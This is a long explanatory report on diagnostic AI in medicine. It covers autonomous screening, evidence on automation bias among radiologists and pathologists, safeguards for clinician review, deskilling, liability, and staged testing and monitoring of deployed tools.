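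For eye disease, the stronger argument for autonomous AI is access to examinations. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100% in the randomised ACCESS trial.

Suppose 100 people have retinopathy that needs referral. If half of them see a specialist who never misses a case, 50 get a diagnosis. If all 100 have the AI test instead, it flags 87. But if only half of those 87 keep their specialist appointment, about 44 reach treatment, fewer than the 50 diagnosed without the test. A clinic that buys the test therefore has to arrange the referrals too.

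A third argument is that a human check on these cases would add little. A radiologist who reviewed 10,000 of the closed mammograms in the example would see two or three cancers, and would find it hard to stay alert knowing each time that the AI had found nothing. Reading the images without seeing the AI's result would be a better check, but would save no time. This argument supports removing the clinician only if the AI's misses are rare among the programme's own patients.

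Specialists miss disease even when they are alert. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so the figures can only be roughly compared with the AI's 87.2%.

### Arguments against, and replies

An image can show a disease that the software is not meant to find. In the IDx-DR trial, the software did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can be signs of macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues reply that the trial was not designed to measure this, and the FDA requires a warning that the test does not screen for other diseases. Someone who would otherwise have had no examination is no worse off, but a patient who hears "no disease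 found" may skip the examination that would have detected glaucoma, so the result should name the one disease the software looked for.

The software may also lack information about why the test was requested. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. The doctor who requested the X-ray can still order the scan, and under their proposal could also ask a radiologist to review the X-ray. This works only if the report states that no radiologist has read the image.

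An AI's miss rate is harder to measure for rare diseases. If a test set contains 30 cases of a disease and the AI misses none, its true miss rate could still be about 10%. Human readers rarely see such diseases either, but they may notice that something looks odd even if they can't name it. In the study AuntMinnie describes, the AI's mistakes were potentially more serious on average than the radiologists'. The lead researcher thought this was probably because radiologists take the clinical situation into account. A hospital should therefore count the AI's misses and also review the worst ones individually.

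Responsibility for errors is also unsettled. Nash and colleagues note that instructions for radiology AI usually make the healthcare professional responsible for all decisions, which makes little sense when no professional has seen the image. A contract can instead make the manufacturer liable. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR accepts liability, but calls this arrangement exceptional. Even with such a contract, the clinic needs a named person who can explain an error to the patient and recall others who may be affected. Patients also appear to be wary of autonomous AI. In a Royal College of Radiologists survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology, but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

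Without a radiologist's report to compare with the AI's result, a programme loses the usual way of finding mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the closed X-rays. At the Finnish error rate, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five errors. In the mammography example, radiologists would have to read about 4,200 closed mammograms to expect to find one cancer, so a programme would also need to link its results to cancer registries.

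### What regulators have accepted

Regulators have accepted these products for narrow tasks. For the eye test, the FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* names a single camera model and limits the test to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA also set conditions for this type of device, which Innolitics reproduces:

- clinical data on accuracy under the expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals;
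- tests of how much results vary between users and cameras;
- a training programme, with evidence of its effect on users' performance;
- a protocol that defines which technical changes could affect safety or effectiveness;
- warnings that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

In Europe, the two X-ray products are certified only to close cases they class as normal, and Vara's certificate is limited to organised screening. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act will require. That requirement does not apply yet, so the certificate does not show that ATMON meets it.

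Certification does not override national rules on who may report an image. Nash and colleagues say that UK radiation regulations require a human operator to sign off each report, which currently makes autonomous X-ray reporting illegal there. This would rule out both ChestLink and Vara's autonomous triage. Retinal photography uses ordinary light, so those regulations do not cover the eye test.

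## Setting up review so that the clinician can overrule the AI

A clinician's review makes AI-assisted diagnosis safer only if she can tell the AI's wrong answers from its right ones. In experiments, clinicians often could not, even in their own specialty. Researchers have tested some of the safeguards that experts recommend, with mixed results. Others are supported by little more than good reasoning.

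### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
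|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. An AI in daily use should be wrong less often than the 12 times in 40 in this experiment, and some of the wrong ratings would not have changed a patient's care. The experiment therefore measures how strongly a suggestion can influence a radiologist, but not how often that influence harms patients.

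Software that marks suspicious areas can also mislead by leaving an area unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with 10 readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers viewed 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with marks from a commercial product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided (about 10 of the 14) and 39% with the AI (five or six).

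Eye tracking suggests a possible reason. On the unmarked cancers, readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second than before. Another eye-tracking study, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, found that radiologists using AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

False marks did less harm, since readers were better at dismissing them with the software than without it. Specificity on the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged rose from 21% to 39%. But readers recalled fewer women in both groups, and they all did the unaided round first, so some of the extra missed cancers may reflect a general reluctance to recall in the second round rather than the AI's influence. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience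 with AI and that the study used one vendor's product.

Taib and colleagues advise AI makers to choose thresholds that reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But readers take longer when there are more marks. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

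### PulmoFoundation: a large gain and a worrying subset

The experiments above contained far more AI errors than a hospital should meet in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used the AI's natural error rate. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with PulmoFoundation, an AI that analyses slides of lung tissue, and once without it. The two readings were in random order and at least four weeks apart. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, the pathologists were right 83.2% of the time without AI and 91.7% with it.

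The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of the AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so these matches don't by themselves show blind obedience. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI.

By subtraction, the pathologists had been right unaided in at most 39 of the 120 readings. The 12 are therefore still a substantial share, at least 31%, of the correct diagnoses that the AI could have spoiled. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 120 readings by eight pathologists probably come from only 15 cases. Unaided, the pathologists were wrong in at least 68% of these readings, compared with 17% overall, so they were weakest on the same cases as the AI.

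Rejecting good advice did more harm in this trial than accepting bad advice. The AI's predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%. In roughly 350 readings, the screen showed a correct prediction but the pathologist's final diagnosis was wrong. The AI may be less accurate elsewhere, because Guo and colleagues had developed it using slides from the hospital where the trial took place.

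### When the pair does better than the AI alone

A small invented example shows what review has to achieve. A clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 cases:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right unaided** | 72 | 8 |
| **Clinician wrong unaided** | 13 | 7 |

The clinician alone is right in 80 cases and the AI alone in 85. Working together, they could be right in as many as 93, if the clinician accepted every useful correction and rejected every harmful one. If *a* is the share of the 13 useful corrections she accepts, and *m* is the share of the 8 cases in which the AI misleads her:

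Cases right together = 72 + 13a + 8(1 − m)

This assumes that she keeps every answer on which both were right and that nobody rescues the cases both got wrong.

| Useful corrections accepted | Misled in half of the 8 | Misled in a fifth of the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| 60% | 83.8 | 86.2 |
| 80% | 86.4 | 88.8 |

A clinician who accepts 60% of the useful corrections does better with the AI than without it in both columns. But if the AI misleads her in half of the 8 cases, the pair is right in 83.8 cases, fewer than the AI's 85. The pair is right more often than the AI alone only if the AI misleads her in less than 35% of those 8 cases.

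The acceptance rate of 60% is realistic. Judging by the PulmoFoundation figures, the pathologists accepted a little under 60% of the useful corrections, although they might have made some of those corrections on a second reading even without the AI.

General warnings to distrust the AI may achieve nothing, because a safeguard has to help the clinician distinguish good advice from bad. If warnings cut the share of cases in which she is misled from 50% to 20%, but also cut her acceptance of useful corrections from 60% to 40%, she and the AI together would be right in 83.6 cases instead of 83.8.

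The totals also count all errors equally. If the 8 cases that only the clinician gets right include a torn aorta, and the 13 that only the AI gets right are mostly harmless cysts, getting fewer cases right overall could be better for patients.

### Safeguards, tested and untested

| Safeguard | Evidence | How a department could set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion before AI | Tested; little protection by itself | Hide the AI's result until the clinician has saved her own |
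| Explanations | Tested; mixed results | Show them, but do not count on them to expose errors |
| Stated certainty | Tested; a small gain together with a heatmap | Check on local cases that the stated certainty matches accuracy |
| Training | Tutorials tested, with no clear effect; practice on AI errors only recommended | Include local cases that the AI got wrong |
| Protected time | Only recommended | Set the reading pace by how long a careful check takes |
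| Planted test cases | Only recommended as a routine check | Insert past cases with known AI errors, and remove them before anyone acts on them |
| Tracking of overrides | Only recommended | Store the first opinion, the AI's result, the final decision and the confirmed diagnosis |

A clinician who records her opinion before seeing the AI's makes an independent first reading, but she may still abandon a correct opinion once she sees the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw the AI's rating first. When they saw it after their own first reading, they changed a correct answer to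 match the wrong advice in 33.9%.

Those two figures are almost the same, which suggests that the order alone makes little difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI also scored no higher than those who saw it first. The better reason for recording an opinion first is that, without that record, a department cannot tell whether a clinician agreed with the AI or gave way to it.

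Image software often displays a heatmap as an explanation, colouring the areas that most influenced its output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a faulty model. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. About half saw heatmaps with the AI's ratings.

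University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not reverse the loss, even though they highlighted features irrelevant to pneumonia, such as low bone density. To recognise the bias from a heatmap, a clinician would have to realise that highlighted bone meant the model was relying on age.

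Heatmaps did much better in the Pesapane study, where radiologists using them followed wrong advice in 17.8% of cases when the AI went first and 17.2% when it went second, about half the earlier rates. But the heatmaps came in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The altered ratings may also have made the task easier. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original analysis, they could have contradicted the altered ratings, a clue that a real AI error would not give.

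Another test fits the more cautious view. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, in which an AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues' result deserves more weight than Pesapane's because they had many more participants and assigned the heatmaps at random. Breast radiologists may still gain more from heatmaps than general hospital staff do, because they can judge for themselves whether the highlighted tissue looks abnormal.

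A heatmap marks a location, and a certainty level helps the clinician judge how much weight to give the output. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that heatmaps alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, but heatmaps with a certainty level raised it by 2.8%. The certainty level also most affected the radiologists' willingness to change a diagnosis.

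That willingness is useful only if the stated certainty is accurate. A model is well calibrated if it is right in about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Gitau points out that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident. A product that displays 95% but is right in only 75% of such cases would make its errors more persuasive. Gitau also argues for models that give no answer when their confidence is low. If such a model rated a bone marrow cell as 52% likely to be a plasma cell, the screen would show "uncertain" and a haematologist would classify the cell without a suggestion.

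**Training.** Vendors usually train staff at installation. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* reports a simulated test with lung scans in which neither the type of introductory tutorial nor the type of AI output significantly affected radiologists' assessments. With only 140 assessments, the study could have missed a modest effect. The radiologists mostly became more confident after they saw the AI's result.

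Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society that published his study, that teaching users how a system reasons could reduce automation bias. Pesapane and colleagues recommend training on the AI's typical failures and on cases where people and the AI disagreed. Neither study tested this advice, though it is plausible. The Dratsch experiment opened with 10 correct suggestions, much like a sales demonstration. A department could instead begin training with ten local cases, four of which the AI got wrong, and ask each clinician to find the four.

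**Protected time.** None of these experiments varied how long clinicians had, so the argument for protected time rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. A hospital that buys AI to speed up reading will be tempted to raise the daily quota as soon as the software arrives. With PulmoFoundation, median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds while accuracy rose, so faster reading is not always less accurate. But a pathologist who disagrees with the AI may need ten minutes to re-examine a slide, and a quota based on the average reading time would penalise her each time she disagreed.

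A radiology department could test whether its radiologists catch the AI's mistakes by planting old scans on which the AI was wrong. Airport security systems test screeners' attention in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In the simulation that planted errors in drafted messages, most doctors overlooked them. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so a department should pool results over several months or readers. Knowing about the test may also make people more alert than usual, which would inflate their scores but might protect patients.

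**Tracking overrides.** The share of AI results that a clinician overrules is, by itself, a poor measure of how well the clinician uses the AI. In the example of 100 cases, suppose one clinician accepts 60% of the AI's useful corrections and is misled in half of the 8 cases where the AI is wrong and the clinician was right at first. Leaving aside cases that both got wrong, this clinician overrules the AI in 9.2 cases. A second clinician, who accepts 80% of the useful corrections and is misled in only 17.5% of the 8 cases, also overrules it in 9.2. Yet the first clinician is right in 83.8 cases and the second in 89.

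To separate them, a department needs all four items in the table's last row. Once the diagnosis is certain, it can count how many useful corrections each clinician accepted and how often the AI misled her. These counts are too small to be reliable for individuals, so they work better for a whole team. The software should also ask for a reason either for every decision or for none, so that disagreeing is no harder than agreeing. Gitau makes a similar recommendation, but nobody has shown how much such details change decisions.

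### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

A clinician who rarely works without AI may become worse at judging its output. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and CADe software marks possible polyps. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

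According to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures afterwards. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so other changes could explain the fall. Zhou notes that the two groups of patients differed, that the report does not give the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that it is unclear how patients came to have a procedure without AI. The number of advanced growths per procedure did not change.

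ICT&health's *AI "assistance" during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for the procedures done with AI, which is lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. This makes the fall in unaided detection harder to interpret. Either the doctors' skill had fallen so far that the software only partly compensated, or the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case some of the fall had nothing to do with skill.

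A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with CADe, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before CADe | With CADe | After its removal |
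|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as before they used it, so they had neither lost skill nor clearly learned from the AI. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed throughout.

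The Norwegian and Polish results could both fit a modest loss in detection after the AI is removed. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69, with a range from 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian evidence is weaker because all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

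Most research cannot show how using an AI affects a clinician's unaided skill. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they gain experience. They propose trials in which some people start using the software at different times, others stop at different times, and the rest use it throughout or never. Comparing people who have just stopped with those who never started would isolate the effect of past use on unaided skill.

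Until such trials exist, a department can keep some sessions free of AI and compare detection rates in them over time to check whether experienced clinicians are losing their skills. These sessions also prepare staff for days when the software fails. Trainees need them most, because they may never learn to work without AI if they always have it.

### Who answers for an error

A clinician who signs a report is normally responsible for it, even if the error began with the AI. Professional rules generally follow this principle. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors in the United States, holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with AI. In Texas, a statute requires clinicians to review AI-created records.

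Malpractice law applies a different test. In the United States and Britain, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. A clinician who follows wrong AI advice is therefore not automatically negligent, but the advice is no defence if a competent colleague would have seen that it was wrong. If an AI fails to mark a large lung tumour and the radiologist passes the X-ray as normal, her lawyer can argue that the tumour was hard to see, but another radiologist may testify that it was obvious.

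In mock-jury studies, members of the public read about an imaginary lawsuit and decide whether the doctor is to blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that participants judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to give unusual treatment did not similarly improve their view of the doctor. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that participants blamed a radiologist for missing an abnormality more often if an AI had found it than if there had been no AI. They did so less often if they also learned that many of the AI's flags were false. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so these results can only suggest what would happen in court.

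If doctors believe that overruling a correct AI is the greater legal risk, they have a reason to defer to it. A radiologist who considers a mammogram normal may recall the woman anyway because the AI's mark will stay on file. In the example of 100 cases, a clinician who always defers is right in 85, the same as the AI, so the hospital would be paying for a review that doesn't change any diagnoses.

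One objection is that a nominal reviewer takes the blame for a system she does not control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The radiologist who confirms 240 mammograms an hour did not choose the threshold, the pace or the screen layout, but her name is on every report. Dratsch suggests that people check more carefully when they feel accountable. This is a fair reply when they have the means to check, but feeling accountable cannot help this radiologist see a tumour when she works that fast with the images closed.

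Other parties may share the liability. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as ignoring a known fault. In the European Union, a revised product liability directive will let patients claim against the maker of defective software without proving negligence, provided the software goes on sale after 9 December 2026. Gitau notes that the law is still unsettled on how to divide responsibility among a clinician who accepted advice too readily, a developer whose model was overconfident and a hospital that installed it without safeguards.

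Patients are also divided over who is responsible for the AI's errors. In a 2021 survey of women in a breast screening programme, described in the review *Patients’ Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, about 52% thought that software developers and radiologists share responsibility, while 94% wanted a radiologist to always interpret the mammogram.

The clinician who signs a diagnosis can be blamed for errors that stem from the AI's threshold, software updates or the reading pace, though she usually controls none of them. Before anything goes wrong, the hospital should name in writing who is responsible for each. It should also keep a record of what she saw when she decided, including the AI's output, the software version and whether she opened the images. If a patient later sues, that record can show whether she ignored a clear warning or never had a fair chance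 to notice the error.

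## Testing before use, monitoring afterwards and stopping

A diagnostic AI that did well in a trial may still fail with a particular hospital's patients, scanners and staff. The hospital can test it in stages, starting with old cases whose outcomes it already knows. Once the software is in daily use, the hospital has to keep checking it, because patients, equipment and the software change. It also needs a way to switch the software off without harming patients.

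### The order of work

*Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) gives radiology departments a framework with five steps: testing on local data, a limited trial, full deployment, an assessment of value and continued monitoring. The table adds a written description of the use and a period of silent testing.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the use, the patients and the clinician's role | Results that would take effect before a clinician sees them; uses outside the product's clearance | How accurate the software is |
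| 2. Run the software on past local cases | Missed cases and false flags; a suitable operating point | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| 3. Test it silently on live cases | Delays, missing data, cases it cannot process, accuracy on current patients | How clinicians respond; whether patients benefit |
| 4. Start with a limited group | Ignored alerts, slow screens, over-reliance, extra work | Rare harms; problems at other sites |
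| 5. Expand | Differences between sites and shifts | What would have happened without the AI, unless some units start later |

The hospital should set a pass mark for each step before it sees any results. Otherwise, a team that has spent six months installing a tool can easily persuade itself that finding 82% of brain bleeds is enough. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's guidance, *AI Governance*, also recommends explicit go/no-go thresholds. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes that each step also have a named clinical owner, a named technical owner and a rollback procedure.

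### How many past cases a hospital needs

The past cases used for testing should resemble those the software will analyze in practice. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance for US imaging practices, recommends that local test images come from several makes and models of scanner and vary in quality.

The number of diseased patients matters more than the total. Suppose a breast screening service tests an AI on mammograms from 60 women with cancer, and the AI flags all 60. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the AI misses a share *p* of cancers, the chance of seeing no misses among *n* cancers is (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%, which gives the rule of three:

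Upper 95% limit on the miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an AI assistant misses none of the 60 cancers in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 5%. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, a service would need about 10,000 consecutive examinations to include 60 cancers. Lowering the limit to 1% would require 300 cancers with no misses, or about 50,000 examinations. Sepsis is more common on a hospital ward, so if 5% of patients have it, 1,200 admissions would include 60 cases.

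If the AI missed one of the 60 cancers, the upper limit on its true miss rate would rise to about 8%. If it missed 12 (20%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. Estimates for small subgroups are even less certain. If only six of the 60 women had their mammogram on the service's newest machine, the AI could find all six cancers and still have a true miss rate of about 40% on that machine.

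A service can save time by building its test sample from 60 known cancer cases in its archive and a few hundred healthy women. This gives a fair estimate of sensitivity if the 60 include cancers that the original readers missed. Because cancer is much more common in this sample than in the population the service screens, the positive predictive value will be far too high, and the service has to recalculate it using the population's actual cancer rate.

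Testing on past cases can also mislead because the testers know how each case ended. A team might test a sepsis model on past admissions and leave out patients who went home within a day. On a live ward, nobody knows in advance which patients those will be, so the software will score them too. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes a system for running models in hospital records, notes that silent testing can expose this kind of mistake.

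### What silent testing finds

*STEP* (2026) recommends keeping the software unchanged during silent testing, when its output is hidden from clinicians, so that the results describe a single version. The paper cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* shows that a model can perform well on past cases and fail on live ones. The researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Its AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance, fell from 0.90 on past cases to 0.50 in silent testing, when the model ran on live cases without affecting anyone's care. The infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent cases.

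Silent testing can also show how long results take, how often data are missing and how many patients the software covers. Some models depend on tests that doctors order only once they suspect a disease. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) warns that such models may lack key inputs before then.

But clinicians do not see the AI's output during silent testing, so these tests cannot show whether clinicians will follow good advice, reject bad advice or ignore both. At Penda Health, the Kenyan clinics that tested AI Consult, staff who sat with clinicians found a problem that earlier tests had missed. Korom and colleagues report that many clinicians had slow systems, so the advice did not arrive in near real time.

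A hospital also needs a rule for cases where the hidden AI flags a brain bleed but the radiologist reports a normal scan. One option is to have a radiologist outside the treating team check serious disagreements daily and call the ward if the AI is right. The hospital should count these calls separately because they change care that the test was not meant to affect.

The length of the test depends on the disease. A service that screens 40,000 women a year would reach 10,000 examinations in three months but would need two years or more to learn which women developed interval cancers. No formal guidance exists on how to run a silent evaluation, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that an international project is writing guidance and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory.

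### From a few users to everyone

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has put 17 of its own imaging algorithms into practice since 2019. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how it introduces them. Mayo first releases an algorithm on a small scale to check that it receives the right images and that the computers can handle the load. Radiologists who volunteer then use it in their normal work. If it appears safe and useful, Mayo usually releases it to everyone at one site before other sites.

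The clinicians who volunteer to use an assistant first are probably keener and more careful than those who start later, so a hospital should repeat its checks when the less willing begin. It should also keep a comparison group for as long as it can. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who did not have it and logged the alerts they would have received, so the researchers could compare how often each group's decisions set off an alert. A hospital with ten wards could do much the same by switching an alert on in two wards a month, in random order.

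### What to monitor for each use

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It advises hospitals to check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about patients, but sets no numerical limits. The reasons to pause in the table are suggestions for a department to adapt.

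| Use | Quick signals | Slower checks | Example of a reason to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and data extraction | Share of drafts signed unchanged; time spent before signing | Important errors in signed notes and extracted facts, against recordings and source documents | More important errors than before the hospital bought the tool |
| Diagnostic suggestions | How often clinicians change a decision after advice | Whether those changes were right | Advice spoils more decisions than it improves |
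| Alerts | Alerts per ward per day; response times; override rate | Share of alerts that were right; patients with sepsis but no alert | Data stop reaching the software, or staff cannot answer the alerts |
| Scan triage | Share of scans flagged; average and longest waits for unflagged scans | Missed urgent findings, and how long they waited | Unflagged scans repeatedly exceed the maximum wait |
| Reading alongside a clinician, or as second reader | Recall rate; arbitrations; override rate | Cancers found; interval cancers | Recall rate leaves its usual range after a software update |
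| Reporting with no clinician | Share of cases closed; share it cannot process | Random sample of closed cases; cancer registry | Share of cases closed jumps |

A department needs the quick signals because the slower checks require a confirmed diagnosis, which may take months or years. Vara's ATMON system tracks several of these signals for mammography. The signals can show that something has changed, but not whether patients have been harmed. For example, if the AI starts to flag more chest X-rays in January, the cause may be a fault or an outbreak of pneumonia.

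### When clinicians almost never overrule the AI

An override rate near zero can mean that the AI is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. A department can tell the two apart if it recorded how often clinicians and the AI disagreed during silent testing.

Suppose radiologists read 5,000 scans with the AI's output hidden, and their reports differ from it on 300. Once the department turns the display on, they overrule the AI on only 15 of the next 5,000. Experts then review the 300 earlier disagreements. If the AI was right in 290 of them, the radiologists should overrule it about 10 times per 5,000 scans, so 15 overrides is close to what careful review would produce. If the AI was right in only 180, they should have overruled it about 120 times, and their reports probably contain at least 105 errors that they would have avoided with the AI hidden.

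A department that did not make this record can have an expert read a random sample of current cases without seeing the AI's output or the signed report. If the AI is wrong in 3% of the sample but clinicians overrule it in only 0.2% of cases, they catch at most one error in 15. For results that are almost always normal, reading times and planted test cases are still a better check.

A high override rate can also have more than one cause. In an earlier draft of its guidance, the American College of Radiology treated it as a way to find both users who need more training and models that perform badly.

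### Drift, and two tools that stopped running

Drift is a change in performance after deployment. It may occur when a hospital buys a new scanner, changes its imaging protocol, starts treating older patients or adopts a new definition of a disease. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* explains that an operating point chosen using old cases stays suitable only as long as new cases resemble them.

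Experts differ on how likely a decline in performance is. Five radiology societies, in their 2024 statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tell users to expect it even if the software never changes. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls it a risk rather than a certainty. It cites a study in which 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but these came from many fields, so the figure can't be used to predict how many medical tools will decline. Both views give a hospital reason to monitor its tools, but they may lead to different responses when results worsen. A department that assumes decline may retrain a model before looking for a simpler cause.

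The Mayo Clinic cases had simple causes. Cook and colleagues noticed that two algorithms had dropped to zero runs a week. One maps nerve fibres in the brain from MRI scans. Someone had changed the description of a scan series, so the software that sends images to the algorithm no longer recognised them. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team had updated the software's rules. The other algorithm outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. A change in the computer system had stopped images from reaching it, and the team retired it because another model could do the same job.

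Both tools had stopped receiving images but had not become less accurate. This kind of failure can be dangerous when staff depend on a tool to prompt them. If a sepsis alarm stops receiving data, nurses get no alerts and may assume that no patient has sepsis. A loss of accuracy is harder to detect. Counting how often a tool runs would not reveal a problem like that of the model for infants' kidneys, which kept producing scores that were no better than chance. Mayo therefore combines automatic alerts for technical failures with weekly charts, staff reports of wrong results and a yearly review. Its monitoring system also sends an alert when images arrive from a scanner model that is new to the system.

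According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often monitor AI tools through informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, which may reveal a problem late.

### When the vendor changes the software

A software update can immediately change a product's performance. In the United States, a maker with an authorised predetermined change control plan, like the one for UpDoc's insulin app, can release the planned changes without a new submission. The product stays within its clearance, but the hospital is then using a version it has never tested.

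The American College of Radiology asks makers to tell customers before releasing a new version and to report any change in performance for particular groups of patients. It asks imaging practices to record which version they use and what the change plan covers, and to train users again after each update. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises repeating every pre-deployment test whenever someone refines the model.

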